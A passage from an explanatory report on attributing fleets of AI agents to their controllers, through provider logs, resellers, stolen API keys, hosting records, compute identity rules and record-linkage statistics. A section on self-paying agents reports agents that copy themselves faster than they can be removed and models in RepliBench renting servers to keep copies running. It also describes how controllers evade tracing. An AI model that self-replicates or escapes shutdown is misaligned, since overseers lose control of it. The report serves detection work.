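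DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. The accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of traffic and were active at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing work among them. The graph method uses this kind of evidence, and the signals together are much harder to explain by chance than any one alone. They show that the accounts belonged together but not who ran them, so Anthropic relied on request metadata, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

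Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, made through hundreds of accounts of several types. The variety made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish the details of the match, which would be very strong evidence if it was an email address but fairly weak if it was only, say, a first name and a city.

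MiniMax accounts for most of the total, with more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes this campaign to MiniMax based on metadata and infrastructure, and adds that the activity matched MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. The quick move is good evidence that someone was coordinating the accounts, but weaker evidence of who it was, because many heavy users would want to try a new model immediately.

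Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic did not publish the account list, the addresses, the metadata fields or an error rate, and nobody else has its logs. Withholding them is reasonable, since the logs contain other people's data and disclosure could help people avoid detection, as in the Bitcoin Fog case. But in the Bitcoin Fog case, a defence expert could at least dispute the method in court. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and argues in the same post for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. I think it is easy to believe that the accounts were coordinated, and plausible that the named companies were responsible, but the evidence for the names is Anthropic's word.

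Showing that the linked accounts were used for distillation requires separate evidence. The volume of DeepSeek's campaign, 150,000 exchanges, is weak evidence by itself, because thirty engineers whose coding agents each made 250 requests a day would reach it in 20 working days. Anthropic relies on the content of the exchanges, which included requests to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such output is more useful for training a model than for most other work.

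### Replies and later accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected later accusations about Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released in July 2026. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation with commentary, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second argument is about whether the conduct is wrong, not who controlled any account. Analysts made a similar point about the February claims, telling CNBC that the line between legitimate and illicit distillation can be blurry, according to a post on the site of MEXC, a crypto exchange.

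According to the same post, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a letter earlier that February that DeepSeek still appeared to be trying to distill the most advanced models. OpenAI has its own logs, so the letter somewhat supports Anthropic's claim about DeepSeek, although the two companies have similar commercial interests.

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs, including Zhipu and Xiaomi, and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that the operators used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, and that some labs bought transcripts of other people's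 conversations from resellers. Buying transcripts leaves no account belonging to the lab for Anthropic to find.

*U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory issued by the US National Security Agency on 8 September. The advisory is separate evidence only to the extent that the agencies did not rely on the providers' logs.

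### Resellers and their customers

Customers in China can't buy Claude from Anthropic directly, so many of the requests came through resellers. A reseller opens many accounts and forwards each customer request through whichever account is available. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it.

The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, cards and servers. Linking them correctly identifies the reseller but also groups all its customers into one cluster. This is a false merge for anyone trying to find who controls a fleet of agents, like the false merges caused by exchanges' pooled wallets on a blockchain. A single customer's requests may also be scattered over hundreds of accounts.

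Anthropic says this network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect. To count one lab's exchanges in such a network, Anthropic would have to separate individual requests, most likely by their prompts, and the figure of 16 million depends on how well it did this. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts belonged to resellers. If the 24,000 include the 20,000 accounts, a reseller rather than a lab probably opened most of the "fraudulent accounts".

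The labs may also have acted as resellers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused some of them of forwarding their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. If this is right, a lab's customer could direct thirty agents without knowing that they run on Claude. Anthropic would trace the accounts to the lab, which paid for the requests but did not direct the agents.

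A provider can sometimes find the account behind an agent by searching its logs for text that somebody planted where the agent would read it. If the agent's operator buys access through a reseller, this search also finds only the reseller's account.

### Stolen keys

A stolen API key leads the provider to the victim of the theft. The cloud-security company Sysdig calls the use of other people's paid model access "LLMjacking" and has tracked it since 2024. The thieves often run a proxy, a server that holds many stolen keys and uses them to forward its users' requests. Morin (2026) explains in *LLMjacking* that the proxy gives users one place to connect and hides the keys from them.

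Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Its statistics page showed over two billion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) in four and a half days. The proxy held 32 OpenAI keys from 13 organisations, and others for Google, Amazon and Microsoft services. Sysdig estimates that this use cost the keys' owners almost $50,000, assuming that the models read and wrote equal amounts of text. The proxy's counter showed about $22,000 because it applied the lower price for reading to all tokens. The actual cost was probably between the two, since models tend to read more than they write because chat programs usually resend the earlier conversation with every message.

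If OpenAI had looked only at the account holders, it would have found 13 organisations that had nothing to do with the requests. Linking the accounts might have made things worse. The requests made with all 13 organisations' keys came from the same proxy, so a graph that gave the proxy's address a high weight would have put the victims in one cluster. The cluster would have correctly shown that somebody was using the keys together, but every account name in it would have belonged to a victim.

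A change in behaviour can help distinguish hijacked accounts from fake ones. Stringhini and colleagues found a group of accounts with long, ordinary histories that had suddenly begun to log in from a large, shared set of IP addresses, and suspected that criminals had taken them over. The same check could show that a company's API key may have been stolen, for example if someone starts using it at night to send role-play prompts from an unfamiliar server.

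Stolen access has since become a more organised business. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) ran honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks, and captured 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. They connected some of this activity to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. They linked the marketplace to another online service through shared domain settings, and to an operator who used the alias "Hecker". The buyers, who would be the ones running agents, remained unknown. Some of the 35,000 sessions came from a separate campaign, which made up 60% of the traffic by late January.

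In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a case against a group it calls Storm-2139, over the use of stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service, which runs OpenAI's models. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft knew them only by their websites and software at the time. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who modified the tools and sold access; and users, who made images, including sexual images of celebrities.

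A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then began discussing one another's identities online, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more in the United States. The stolen keys could not have revealed those names, because the keys belonged to Microsoft's customers. According to Microsoft's amended complaint, one defendant also had a version of the proxy software for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft's logs would not have shown requests sent to Google's cloud.

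Some agents leave even fewer traces because they use model servers that their owners exposed to the internet by mistake. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no key by default and does not bill users. The owner may notice that the computer is busy, but there is no customer account to link to anything.

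### Borrowed home connections

A residential proxy sends its customers' traffic through household internet connections, so the traffic reaches websites from a home's address rather than a rented server's. The people in the house may not know about it. Residential proxies weaken address evidence because they can make one controller's accounts appear to be in many different homes, and because the controller may share an address with strangers, including the household.

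The infected home computers in the EvilCohort study had much the same effect and delayed detection. The webmail service usually suspended a spam account within a day if it was accessed from only one IP address, but an account accessed from many could last as long as a week. EvilCohort could still find such accounts because the criminals kept reusing the same computers. A much larger supply of home IP addresses might leave too little overlap for this method to work, although the study did not test this.

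Prompts may still link sessions to one operator when the IP addresses change. In June 2026 Sysdig watched someone use an exposed Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool in four sessions over two days, each from a different residential IP address in India. Clark attributes all four sessions to one operator because the tool sent the same elaborate instructions and worked on the same private practice targets. He thinks the addresses changed because residential IP addresses ordinarily do, not because several people were working in parallel.

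The attribution is convincing because the developer was still adding stages to this private tool during the first day, and the version that returned two days later had all of them from the start. A stranger is unlikely to have obtained a copy that quickly. The same match would be much weaker evidence if the tool were a published agent program, whose users all send nearly identical instructions.

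## What cloud and hosting records show

The program that sends an agent's requests to the model provider usually runs outside the provider's systems, often on a rented server. The hosting company knows which customer rents the server, and if it accepts connections from strangers, anyone on the internet can examine it.

### What outsiders can see

| Trace | What an investigator learns | Why unrelated servers may share it |
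|---|---|---|
| IP address range | Which hosting company holds the address | Thousands of customers rent from the same range |
| Domain registration | When somebody bought the name, from which seller, and sometimes who | The large sellers have millions of customers |
| Historical DNS records | Which IP addresses a domain name pointed to in the past | Hosts pass an address on when a customer leaves |
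| TLS certificate | The domain names and public key a server uses for encrypted connections | One company may handle connections for many websites |
| SSH host key | The key that identifies a server to the people who log in to manage it | Ready-made disk images may already contain a key |
| Server fingerprint | Which software and settings the server probably uses | Most people keep the default settings |

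Certificates and SSH host keys are the most useful of these because each contains a public key with a matching secret key, which a server needs to complete a connection. If two servers use the same secret key, somebody put a copy on both. The inference is similar to the one for Bitcoin, where a person who signs for two addresses probably holds both keys.

Suppose an agent keeps sending people to a website, and an investigator wants to know what else its controller runs.

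1. The investigator connects to the website's server, saves its certificate and computes a hash, a short code that in practice identifies that exact file.
2. Several companies regularly scan the internet and archive the certificates they receive. The investigator searches an archive for the hash and finds it at five other IP addresses.
3. The investigator connects to all five to check that each still uses the certificate and holds the secret key.
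4. The certificate lists three domain names. Historical DNS records show that one of them pointed to a seventh server last spring.
5. The seventh server has a different certificate, but its SSH host key also appears on two more machines.

This search leads from one server to eight others, but the links vary in strength. The first five servers currently hold the same secret key. The link to the seventh is less certain because the hosting company may have given that address to a new customer since the spring. If it did, the SSH key and the last two machines belong to a stranger.

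A shared SSH host key can also mislead. Hosting companies start new machines from an image, which is a copy of a disk with the software already installed. If a controller makes an image of one server and starts thirty more from it without generating new keys, all of them may present the same host key, and the match correctly links them. But if a software vendor publishes an image with a key inside, the servers of every customer who uses it present that key too. A key on 40,000 servers is obviously a default, but when only twelve servers share a key, they could be one controller's fleet or belong to twelve customers of an obscure vendor. The investigator therefore needs to find out where the image came from.

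Shared hosting causes similar mistakes, since one server may hold hundreds of customers' websites. Content delivery networks also cause them, because these companies pass many websites' traffic through their own servers, so an outsider sees the network's server instead of the customer's. *A novel TLS-based Fingerprinting approach that combines feature expansion and similarity mapping* (2024) presents a method for finding finer differences between servers, because malicious sites behind these networks look so much like the other sites there.

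### How accurate server fingerprints are

A scanner fingerprints a server by sending it a set of connection requests and recording how the server responds to each one, for example which encryption method it picks. The responses depend on the server's software and settings. *Active TLS Stack Fingerprinting* (2022) tested whether these fingerprints could identify command-and-control servers, which criminals use to direct infected computers, and checked the results against blocklists of known servers.

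Some fingerprints occurred on only one type of command server, but they made up a small part of the observations. The results improved when the method also used the line of text in which many web servers list their software's name and version. At its most precise, 99% of the servers the combined method flagged were command servers, and it found 35% of those newly added to the blocklists. For every 1,000 servers added, that would mean about 350 correct detections, three or four false alarms and 650 misses.

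The 99% figure refers to identifying the type of server, not to whether two matching servers share a controller. Two criminals who buy the same program can end up with the same server fingerprint. An investigator could use a match to choose which servers to examine next, but would need a shared key or an account record to link them to one controller.

Many agents only make outgoing connections, so scans for public servers miss them, but the websites they contact can fingerprint the software that connects. Malware detection gives some idea of how well this would work. In *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020), over 90% of malicious connections used the encryption library that comes with Windows, so their fingerprints matched those of programs such as Microsoft Office. Guessing the most common program for each fingerprint detected malware with 97.31%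 precision but missed most of it. Also considering each connection's destination raised the share of malware found to 88.68%.

That improvement helps someone who watches a whole network, such as an employer. A website's operator sees only connections to that site, so the destination is always the same. Agents that run the same open-source program also tend to have the same fingerprint, whoever controls them.

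### What the hosting company knows

The hosting company can avoid many of these mistakes because its records show which account held an IP address at a given minute, how the customer paid, and when each machine started and from which image. If three accounts start thirty machines within a minute from one private image, the accounts are probably connected, because the image's owner has to share it before another account can use it. Start times alone are weaker evidence, since many customers use software that starts machines automatically at busy hours.

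Customers often upload a public login key when they create a server. If the same key appears under three accounts, one person can probably log in to all the servers. That person may be the controller, or a contractor who manages servers for three unrelated clients.

A hosting company usually knows much less about what its machines do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, points out in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that cloud companies generally have no access to their customers' content. The host may therefore be able to link thirty machines to each other without knowing that they run agents. Thirty agents may also share one machine, because an agent that sends its heavy computation to a model provider needs little computing power. If the customer is a platform that runs agents for other people, the host's records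 lead to the platform.

The account may not contain a real name either. The US Commerce Department asked cloud companies what data they collect before opening an account and learned that this varies, though most require an email address and a payment method.

### Identity checks for people who rent computers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on customers who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model, with an initial threshold of about the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The host would verify the customer and the people who own or control it, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. It could work out a customer's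 computing use from the chip-hours billed, without looking at the customer's data.

The high threshold keeps the scheme cheap, because only a handful of projects would have reached it in 2023. It also excludes almost every fleet of agents. Suppose thirty agents each process ten million tokens a day with a 30-billion-parameter model. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the fleet uses about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. At that rate, it would take about 3,000 years to match the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside estimates give for GPT-4's training.

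Egan and Heim focused on developing models and explicitly left the computing power needed to run them for later work. But a footnote mentions an AI agent that seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they argue that providers should make sure such customers are legitimate legal entities. Their threshold would miss that agent unless it bought an enormous amount of computing power.

They also expected customers to split large projects into smaller ones, as bank customers split deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The scheme therefore depends on hosts recognising when several accounts belong to one customer.

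The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have come much closer to covering agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes identity checks for cloud services of any size, including small virtual servers and free trials. American cloud companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to manage the account. They would also have had to verify foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large AI models. The rule would have covered proxy services and content delivery networks, but not companies that only register domain names.

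Supporters of the rule want to stop attackers from hiding among ordinary American customers. The Record reports that Chinese and Russian hackers rent servers in the United States to get a domestic IP address, and that the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that attackers can quickly replace lost servers, and that foreign resellers may have no customer identity records that a court could demand.

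ITIF's main objection is that the people the government most wants to find will lie. They can use stolen identities, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that somebody else has verified. ITIF also argues that a host can't tell foreign customers from domestic ones unless it checks everybody, because a foreigner could claim to be American. Honest customers would have to hand over scans of identity documents, which hackers could steal, and some would move to providers in other countries.

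These objections are strong against relying on identity checks to learn a controller's true name, but weaker against using the checks to link accounts. A controller who wants thirty verified accounts needs thirty identities or has to reuse some, and a forged passport used on ten accounts still links them. Nobody appears to have measured how often controllers would reuse identities, and ITIF is right that the government published little evidence that the rule would work.

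The check also identifies who controls the customer, but someone else may control the agents. The proposed rule would require hosts to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If Ana runs her agents from a server that Ben's employer rents, the host would identify the employer's owners but not Ana.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

The 2024 rule appears never to have taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step after the consultation closed in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI-reporting provisions.

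Newer American rules focus on access to advanced chips. In January 2026, the government relaxed its policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, on condition that recipients use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives also voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close a loophole that lets customers rent controlled chips through the cloud.

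A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law.

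Chips in the H200's class rate below 21,000 units each, according to the limits in Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, so a customer would need more than 570 of them to cross the threshold. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on one H200. The rule could help show who is behind a Chinese company's large training project, but it would hardly ever apply to a fleet of agents. It also does not cover customers from most countries.

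The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on companies that supply or use AI, and does not require hosting companies to identify their customers. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires sellers of domain names to collect and verify each registrant's name and contact details, whereas the American proposal covered servers and left out domain registration. European privacy law also limits who may see the data. American investigators have found domain owners' details harder to get since the General Data Protection Regulation took effect, according to comments on a preliminary notice that the Commerce Department published in September 2021. ITIF expected the EU to oppose an American system that collected Europeans' identities.

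### Agents that pay for their own servers

Some hosts accept cryptocurrency, which removes the cardholder's name from the billing record. The host still has records of the customer's account, its machines and the IP addresses used to manage them. If the payment is an ordinary one on a public blockchain, anyone who knows the host's receiving address can also see which wallets paid it and where those wallets got their money.

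An agent with a wallet can make such payments itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first, a person supplies the money and accounts. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it spends on models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, but its host can still shut it down. At the third, it copies itself to new servers faster than others can remove the copies. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own code and strategy as conditions change.

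The best-known attempt is Automaton, an open-source agent that the start-up Conway released in 2026. Bankless explains that it regularly checks its wallet balance and has to earn enough to keep running. Conway combines existing parts, including agent wallets and x402 payments, but Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, buys the physical servers for the company's own cloud service. Conway can therefore keep records of the agents that use this service and switch them off.

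TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen described thousands of agents running and using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. These are a founder's claims about his own product, and they show that the agents can spend money. Evidence of independence would be financial records showing that the agents earned the money back, month after month, without top-ups from their owners.

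Alby (2026), which makes Bitcoin payment software, promoted another demonstration, in which an agent created a "child" bot and paid for its infrastructure over the Lightning network. Individual Lightning payments don't appear on Bitcoin's public ledger, so outsiders would see less than with an x402 payment. The demonstration shows that an agent can buy a server without a card, but one purchase is weak evidence that the agent could support itself.

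Qu and colleagues think self-supporting agents could arrive soon, but found limited evidence that any could operate this way for long in realistic conditions. They describe an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for the server, fees and mistakes if the income lasted. They also report that a leading agent completed only 2.5% of projects in a test of freelance work, but that result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026.

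There are fewer direct tests of whether models can obtain computing power. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 RepliBench tests, models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. Newer models may well do better, but the results suggest that identity checks could hinder an agent acting alone more than a person, who can show a passport or buy somebody else's account.

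*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet automates an agent's payments, so they need no human approval, but whoever administers the servers can still turn the agent off. Tracing also depends on how the money is organised, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself. If all the copies use one wallet, an investigator can link them immediately from the ledger. If each copy has its own wallet but pays part of its surplus to the developer, the investigator can use those payments to link the copies and find the developer's wallet. If the copies keep everything they earn, the investigator can trace only the money each one started with. Qu and colleagues expect the first two arrangements to appear earlier, because developers want the income.

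*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes replacing hosting companies with a blockchain market. Owners of computer chips would list them there, agents would bid from their own wallets, and a smart contract would allocate the machines. This is only a design, and there is no evidence yet that agents could run on it. It would eliminate customer accounts but could record each rental on a public ledger, so outsiders might be able to link agents through purchases that only a host can see today.

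### Models on private hardware

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download it. If a controller runs the model on a rented server, the hosting company has an account record but usually no copy of the prompts. If the controller runs both the model and the agent on a computer at home, investigators have no model provider or cloud host to ask. Bankless considers a home setup like this unrealistic for most hobbyists, though an organisation that runs many agents could more easily afford the equipment.

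Websites log the IP address an agent connects from, and an internet provider can often match that address and time to a subscriber. This identifies the controller only if the traffic comes directly from the controller's connection and not through a proxy.

Purchase and electricity records are much less specific. A shop may know who bought a powerful graphics card, but many people buy them for games or video editing, and some resell them. A data-centre chip such as the H200 draws up to 700 watts, or about 17 kilowatt-hours in a day of constant use. A small electric heater uses about the same, so a single machine running thirty agents would be hard to notice on an electricity bill. A building full of such machines would stand out, but the bill wouldn't show whether they ran agents or what the agents did. The computer may hold logs of the prompts and actions, but investigators can read them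 only after finding and seizing it.

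## How separate traces are combined and how errors spread

Strangers can share a network, a schedule, a server image or even a payment card, so investigators rarely rely on a single trace. When they combine several, the result depends on how strong each trace is as evidence and on how common shared control is to begin with.

### Weighing the evidence for one pair

Bayes' rule combines traces, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

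odds after seeing a trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of same-controller pairs that have the trace in common, divided by the share of unrelated pairs that do.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts. One controller runs 100 of them, and 9,900 other people hold one each. The accounts form 49,995,000 pairs, of which 4,950 share a controller. Before anyone looks at the traces, the odds that a random pair shares a controller are 1 to 10,099.

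The provider then notices that two accounts use the same network range. If 40% of the controller's account pairs do this, compared with 2% of unrelated pairs, the likelihood ratio is 20. Matching timing has a ratio of 50 (50% versus 1%), and a shared payment card has a ratio of 5,000 (50% versus 0.01%). These figures are hypothetical.

| Traces the two accounts share | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Probability of a common controller |
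|---|---|---|---|
| None known | 1 | 1 to 10,099 | 0.01% |
| Network range | 20 | 1 to 505 | 0.2% |
| Network range and timing | 1,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Network range, timing and card | 5,000,000 | 495 to 1 | 99.8% |

The 9% for two matching traces is low because unrelated pairs far outnumber the controller's. About 990 of the controller's pairs share both network and timing, but so do about 10,000 unrelated pairs, since even a rare coincidence happens often among 50 million pairs. Requiring a matching card as well leaves 495 of the controller's pairs and about one unrelated pair.

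The same evidence is much weaker in a larger population. If the controller's 100 accounts were among a million, all three traces together would give a probability of only about 5%, because there would be 10,000 times as many unrelated pairs.

People who merge hospital or census records use the same arithmetic, called the Fellegi-Sunter model. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to record-linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, also shows how evidence can lower the odds. For example, if the two accounts use different cards, the odds halve and the 9% becomes about 5%. The drop is small because half of the account pairs run by the same controller also use different cards.

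### When two traces have one cause

Multiplying the ratios and adding the weights of shared identifiers are valid only if the traces are independent. *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm* (Resnick, 2017) gives an example of identifiers that are not independent. Two different people with the same first name are also more likely to have the same surname, because names vary by ethnicity.

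A reseller can cause the same problem with accounts. Suppose about 800 of the 9,900 other customers get their access through one reseller, whose program sends all their requests from one network range and in the same bursts. Any two of these customers match on both network and timing, which adds more than 300,000 coincidental matches to the 10,000 expected. The combined likelihood ratio for network and timing might then be only 30, not 1,000. The probability of a common controller falls from 9% to 0.3% without the card match, and from 99.8% to 94% with it.

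A fall to 94% means that about one link in 16 is wrong instead of one in 500. The review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes a study in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the identifiers were weak and made little difference when they were strong. The example fits this finding as long as the card is separate evidence. If the reseller also pays for its customers' accounts with one card, all three traces have the same cause.

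A provider can avoid some of this error by counting how often unrelated accounts share both network and timing, instead of multiplying two separate rates. To do this, it needs a large set of accounts that it knows are unrelated, which must include customers of resellers.

### How one wrong link spreads

Investigators usually want whole clusters, and they often build them by chaining links. Pairwise precision and pairwise recall measure how good the clusters are. Precision is the share of pairs placed in the same cluster that have a common controller. Recall is the share of all pairs with a common controller that the method placed in the same cluster.

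Suppose a method correctly finds one controller's 100 accounts and another's 50. The two clusters contain 4,950 and 1,225 pairs of accounts, all correct. If one false link then joins the clusters, each of the 100 accounts appears to share a controller with each of the 50, which adds 5,000 wrong pairs. Precision falls from 100% to 6,175 ÷ 11,175, or about 55%.

Recall stays at 100%, so it doesn't reveal the mistake, and the accuracy of individual links barely does. Connecting the members within each of the two original clusters takes as few as 148 correct links in total. Even with that minimum, 148 of the 149 links would be right while nearly half the pairs would be wrong.

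Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* that pairwise scores also give large clusters too much influence. If a platform has one fleet of 1,000 accounts and a hundred fleets of thirty, a method that finds only the large fleet has a pairwise recall of 92%, because that fleet contains most of the pairs. Lauren and colleagues instead pick one record in each true cluster and check whether the method grouped the others with it. By that measure, recall would be 26%, which is a much better description of a method that found one of 101 fleets.

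In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) tested five million records and found that errors can spread severely when links are chained. Precision was only 50% even with a cautious method that didn't chain links, and it fell to 0.1% with chaining because common values joined unrelated records into enormous clusters.

Records with little information are especially likely to cause this. In an example from the same paper, one restaurant record contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". Nothing in it contradicts the records for a Sakura Sushi in Portland or another in Seattle, so it matches both and joins the two restaurants. An account with one login and no payment history could join two fleets in the same way.

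Avoiding chains altogether can miss many true matches. On a set of 1,879 bibliography records where the matching was much more accurate, chaining reduced precision only from 99% to 91%, and the published scores imply that recall rose from about 19% to 86%.

### Keeping separate clusters apart

One way to reduce false merges is to require two independent links before merging clusters. There are 5,000 possible links between a cluster of 100 accounts and a cluster of 50. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 5%, but the chance of at least two is only about 0.1%. This protection disappears if both links come from the same reseller. The rule also misses controllers whose two groups of accounts share only one card.

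Pavani and colleagues check each proposed merger of two clusters by taking up to three typical records from each and comparing every pair across the two. They cancel the merger if any comparison fails. In the five-million-record test, this check kept precision at 50%. It couldn't repair links that were already wrong, and on a set of music records it still did worse than never merging clusters.

Other methods use all the links around a record to assign it to a cluster. Lauren and colleagues tested eleven clustering methods on synthetic data and on South African laboratory records for HIV patients. The best ones, including the Louvain method that EvilCohort used on webmail accounts, reduced errors by up to 66% compared with chaining. On the laboratory records, the best method reduced missed matches by 58% but false matches by only 18%, so most of the benefit came from finding links that a fixed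 threshold had rejected.

These methods can wrongly count many weak links as strong evidence. Lauren and colleagues therefore remove weak links first and later merge clusters that have at least one very strong link between them. The second step seems risky for tracing agents because a stolen card could produce a very strong match between accounts with different controllers, whereas patient records that match very strongly usually belong to the same patient.

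Investigators can also exclude hubs, such as exchanges, that connect thousands of unrelated people. In their comparison of wallet behaviour, Bartnicki and Chudziak similarly removed contracts that were too widely used or too typical of one class of wallet, which eliminated about a quarter of all transactions. In one version of the test, the gap in average similarity between pairs of Sybil wallets and pairs of ordinary wallets then nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23. But they chose the contracts using the wallets' labels, which an investigator looking for an unknown fleet wouldn't have.

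Whatever the method, reporting a confidence for each link makes the result easier to check. Analysts can also use these confidences to choose which link to examine first, usually a doubtful one that holds two large groups together. *TransClean* (2025) automates part of this check. It restores a doubtful link if its matching model accepts all the other matches that the link would imply. If a link joins only two records and implies no other matches, a person checks it, until the budget for manual checks runs out.

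### Why the likelihood ratios are hard to estimate

A provider can estimate how often unrelated accounts share a card by examining millions of ordinary accounts. Estimating how often one controller's accounts share a card is much harder, because it requires confirmed fleets, and there are few. A fleet of 100 accounts provides 4,950 pairs, but they all reflect one controller's habits, so they are weaker evidence than 4,950 independent pairs would be.

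The confirmed cases are also unrepresentative. Suppose a provider found most of its known fleets by looking for shared cards. Nearly all the confirmed pairs of accounts in its data will share a card, so the provider may conclude that controllers almost always reuse cards. This makes a shared card look like stronger evidence than it is. It also makes different cards look like strong evidence that two accounts have different controllers, so the provider will keep missing controllers who use a separate card for each account.

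Researchers often create ground-truth labels from one of the traces they want to study. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) uses writing style to link 513,705 escort advertisements, and it creates its labels by grouping advertisements that contain the same phone numbers. If an advertiser changed both number and style, the labels would count that person as several people, and a method that made the same mistake would score well.

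Controllers can also change their behaviour once they know what investigators look for. Bartnicki and Chudziak simulated this by changing the timing of Sybil wallets' transactions, reordering some and adding ordinary-looking ones. At the highest setting, which altered about half of the transactions, their compression method still recognised 98% of the wallets, while a conventional trained model recognised 82%. Both had recognised 100% before the changes. That is far better than they did in the study's main test, so this task was evidently easier. The changes were also the researchers' guesses about what a controller might do.

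### Tests that combined several traces

An early attempt to combine writing with payments is *Backpage and Bitcoin*, a 2017 paper by Portnoff, Huang and colleagues on advertisements for sex. They wanted to group advertisements by their real owner, because many different people advertised by one owner can be a sign of trafficking. Their method had two parts:

1. A trained program compared the writing in two advertisements and judged whether they had the same author.
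2. The website Backpage published an advertisement as soon as it received payment, so the researchers looked for Bitcoin payments submitted at about the time each one appeared. If several advertisements by one author led to the same wallet, the wallet's owner had probably paid for all of them.

The second part helps because it can fail for different reasons from the first. Two people may copy the same template without paying from the same wallet. Timing alone may leave several candidate payments for a single advertisement, but the same wallet is unlikely to match many advertisements by chance.

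The program judged authorship correctly 96% of the time. If it was equally accurate for same-author and different-author pairs, a match has a likelihood ratio of 96 ÷ 4, or 24. In the example with 10,000 accounts, a match would raise the probability of a common controller to only 0.2%, so even a program this accurate needs support from other traces.

NYU Tandon's *Follow the Bitcoin to Find Victims of Human Trafficking* reports that the team correctly grouped 89% of advertisements by author and had a high success rate in finding the payments for several dozen advertisements it had placed itself. The team could not confirm its matches for other people's advertisements. The test on its own advertisements shows that payment matching can work, but not how often it picks an unrelated person's payment.

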